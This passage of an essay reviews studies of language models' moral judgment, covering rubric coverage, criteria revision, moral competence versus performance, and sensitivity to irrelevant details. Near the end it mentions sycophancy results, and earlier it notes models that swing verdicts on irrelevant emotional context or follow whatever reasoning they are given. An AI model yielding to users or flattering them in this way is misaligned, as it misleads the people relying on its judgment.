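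In the same paper, Zhu and Lazar also used a program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. It found a close match for only 53.5 per cent of the philosophers' points. They warn that the program can fail to match two versions of the same point, so this figure is probably too low, and the earlier figure of 89 per cent may be too high.

They also found that the models listed many considerations the philosophers hadn't. In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write a tribute to a much-loved band after credible allegations against its singer. The philosophers' list and GPT-5.4's both seem sensible but incomplete. The philosophers noted that the other members might be blameless and that another journalist might write the article anyway. GPT-5.4 listed the journalist's lifelong devotion to the band as a possible source of bias and suggested asking an editor.

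Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only the model had made and 2,542 that only the philosophers had made, a ratio of 2.26. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical advice or how to frame the dilemma, such as presenting both sides fairly. Without that category, the ratio falls to about 1.6. Some of the models' advantage also comes from writing longer lists. GPT-5.4 averaged about 36 criteria per dilemma, and the philosophers averaged about 23.

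Finally, Zhu and Lazar argued that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. One criterion required an answer to say that refusing medication would leave "your therapist with an unclear path forward", which a good answer could easily omit. GPT-5.4 rewrote it to require the practical implications of declining medication. The average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3 after GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revised 44 per cent of the criteria in this way.

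A vaguer criterion is easier to satisfy, so the scores were almost bound to rise. The revised test also barely distinguishes between models, since Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. But Zhu and Lazar are right that an answer can lose marks on the original test without being a bad answer.

Chiu and colleagues collected a small human comparison, which helps answer the objection that nobody can tell how good a score of 60 is without one. They had experts write analyses of about 500 words for 30 dilemmas. The best analyses averaged 0.53 for one group of experts and 0.55 for another. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the models' average of 72 out of 100 is well above the experts'. The formula as printed could also run from −1 to 1, which would put the experts at about 77. On either reading, the models did not do badly against the experts.

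### Performance and competence

A high score on any of these tests is evidence of moral performance. In February 2026, Julia Haas, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, argued in *Nature* that researchers should also test for moral competence. "You can perform well but not understand," says their co-author Joshua May, who teaches philosophy at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, in the university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026). The article reports that by competence the researchers mean basing morally appropriate outputs on morally relevant considerations.

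The difference matters most in cases that nobody has tested. The designers of a system that allocates organs for transplant can check its decisions about a few thousand past patients, but they also need to know what it will decide for the next one. A system that decides for good reasons is more likely to keep deciding well. Haas and her colleagues describe three obstacles to finding out whether a model decides for good reasons.

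Language models may do well on moral tests by imitation, since they have read most of the questions that people have devised, along with commentary on the answers. Haas and her colleagues therefore want new cases in which the familiar answer is wrong. They give the example of an unusual family created by artificial insemination. A model that had only learned to associate tangled family trees with incest might condemn the family, although no incest had occurred.

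Another obstacle is that moral considerations interact. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are hiding her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and her colleagues propose writing cases with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not. A competent model should change its verdict when testers add the party and keep it when they change the day. Testers should also vary the wording and format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or allowed a short reply in their own words.

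The remaining obstacle is disagreement between cultures, for instance over how much grown children owe their parents. If a model gives different advice in Lagos and Oslo, it might be inconsistent, or it might be responding properly to a relevant difference. Haas and her colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest it may take an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

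May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. The lack of a good test is not itself evidence that current systems lack it. But some researchers have already tested models by changing the irrelevant parts of a case, and the models often did poorly.

### Adding details that don't matter

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, point out that most moral test cases have had a lot of help from their authors. The author leaves out the weather and the furniture, uses words like "steal" and "save", and finishes by asking what the person should do. Anything left in the story is probably important. In life, people have to notice for themselves that somebody is hurt. (Seth Lazar co-wrote this paper as well as the much more optimistic one with Zhu.)

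In Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, six models and some members of the public answered questions about twelve published cases, including Heinz and the drug. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs, without a list of correct points. They judged four of the six models better than the human writers at identifying the morally important features, and no model worse at anything. For the second experiment, the researchers used twelve unpublished stories, removed the loaded words and added irrelevant details. Three of the six models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, did worse than the human writers at identifying what mattered.

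They report the differences as log-odds, which are easier to understand as percentages:

chance that a judge prefers the model's answer = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*b*))

In this formula, *b* is the model's advantage over the human writers. GPT-4o had the largest advantage in the first experiment, 0.33, so a judge would prefer its answer to a human's about 58 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest disadvantage in the second, −0.35, so a judge would prefer its answer about 41 per cent of the time. These differences are real but not enormous. In the second experiment, no model differed significantly from the human writers in drawing a conclusion from the features they had found.

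The human answers were also better than average, because Kilov and colleagues had picked the best of several for each story. In the first experiment most of the judges lived in North America, and in the second most lived in Britain. Without a comparison that used the same judges, and the same stories with and without the clutter, we can't tell how much of the change came from the clutter, the new stories or the new judges. The judges also rated professional philosophers no higher than the other human writers, either because philosophers are no better at this or because the judges couldn't tell that they were.

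Other studies more directly changed the questions put to models. According to Zhu and Lazar, Shaw and colleagues found in 2026 that irrelevant emotional context could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. Maier described a similar fault, a leaning towards "yes" or "no", found in a 2025 study with Vanessa Cheung and Falk Lieder. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that very slight changes to the labels in Moral Machine prompts were enough to change researchers' conclusions about what a model preferred.

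These findings are compatible with the high coverage that Zhu and Lazar found. A model might list every consideration that bears on a case and then let a sad but irrelevant story about a dog affect its verdict. People do this too, and we would say that they know which considerations matter but don't always judge by them.

There is some evidence that models' reasons affect their verdicts. Chiu and colleagues replaced three models' written reasoning on 30 dilemmas with reasoning by a human expert. The models switched their choice in 81 to 92 per cent of cases when the expert argued for the other action, compared with roughly 1 to 10 per cent when the expert argued for the action they had already chosen. But a model that accepted any argument it was given would behave in the same way, so competence requires more than verdicts that follow the written reasoning.

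These studies don't show whether resistance to irrelevant details improves with general ability. Researchers could test this by taking models as varied as those Ren and colleagues used and measuring how often each changes its verdict when only an irrelevant detail changes. They would also have to change relevant details, since a model that always answered "no" would never change its verdict at all.

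### Did moral judgment come first?

Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, earned more than half of the available marks on philosophers' criteria for their open answers. Neither is generally intelligent. They can hold a conversation, but they make frequent mistakes in mathematics and can't be relied on to carry out a long plan. If moral judgment required general intelligence, they should have been unable to answer this well. Delphi, which had even fewer other abilities, had already given acceptable verdicts on everyday situations, though unlike these models it couldn't explain them.

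Different parts of moral ability seem to have developed at different times. By 2023, models could recognise many moral considerations. Later models, small as well as large, gave fuller answers. Models may not yet give steady verdicts, and the sycophancy results suggest that good conduct depends on something other than greater capability. The fallback claim that *reliable* moral judgment needs general intelligence remains untested.

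A defender of the necessity claim can reply that command of language is already a large part of general intelligence. To say anything sensible about the music journalist, a model has to know what a tribute is, how allegations can harm people, why readers might care and what refusing an assignment can do to a career. One of Descartes's two tests of reason was the ability to reply fittingly to whatever anyone says. On this view, the small models show that a good deal of general intelligence had arrived by 2023, in programs small enough to run on a laptop, rather than that moral judgment came first.

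This reply has some merit, and we would expect the high correlation for ETHICS if both kinds of test draw on broad knowledge of language and the world. But like the similar reply about GPT-4, it defends the claim only by weakening it.

Command of language also doesn't explain all the differences between models. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B both write fluent English, but their open answers scored 53.5 (on 100 dilemmas) and 69.7 (on 500). Fluency also helps only once somebody has put the situation into words. Zhu and Lazar cite EgoNormia, a study that tested whether models could judge from first-person video what social norms required. Even the best models did far worse than people.
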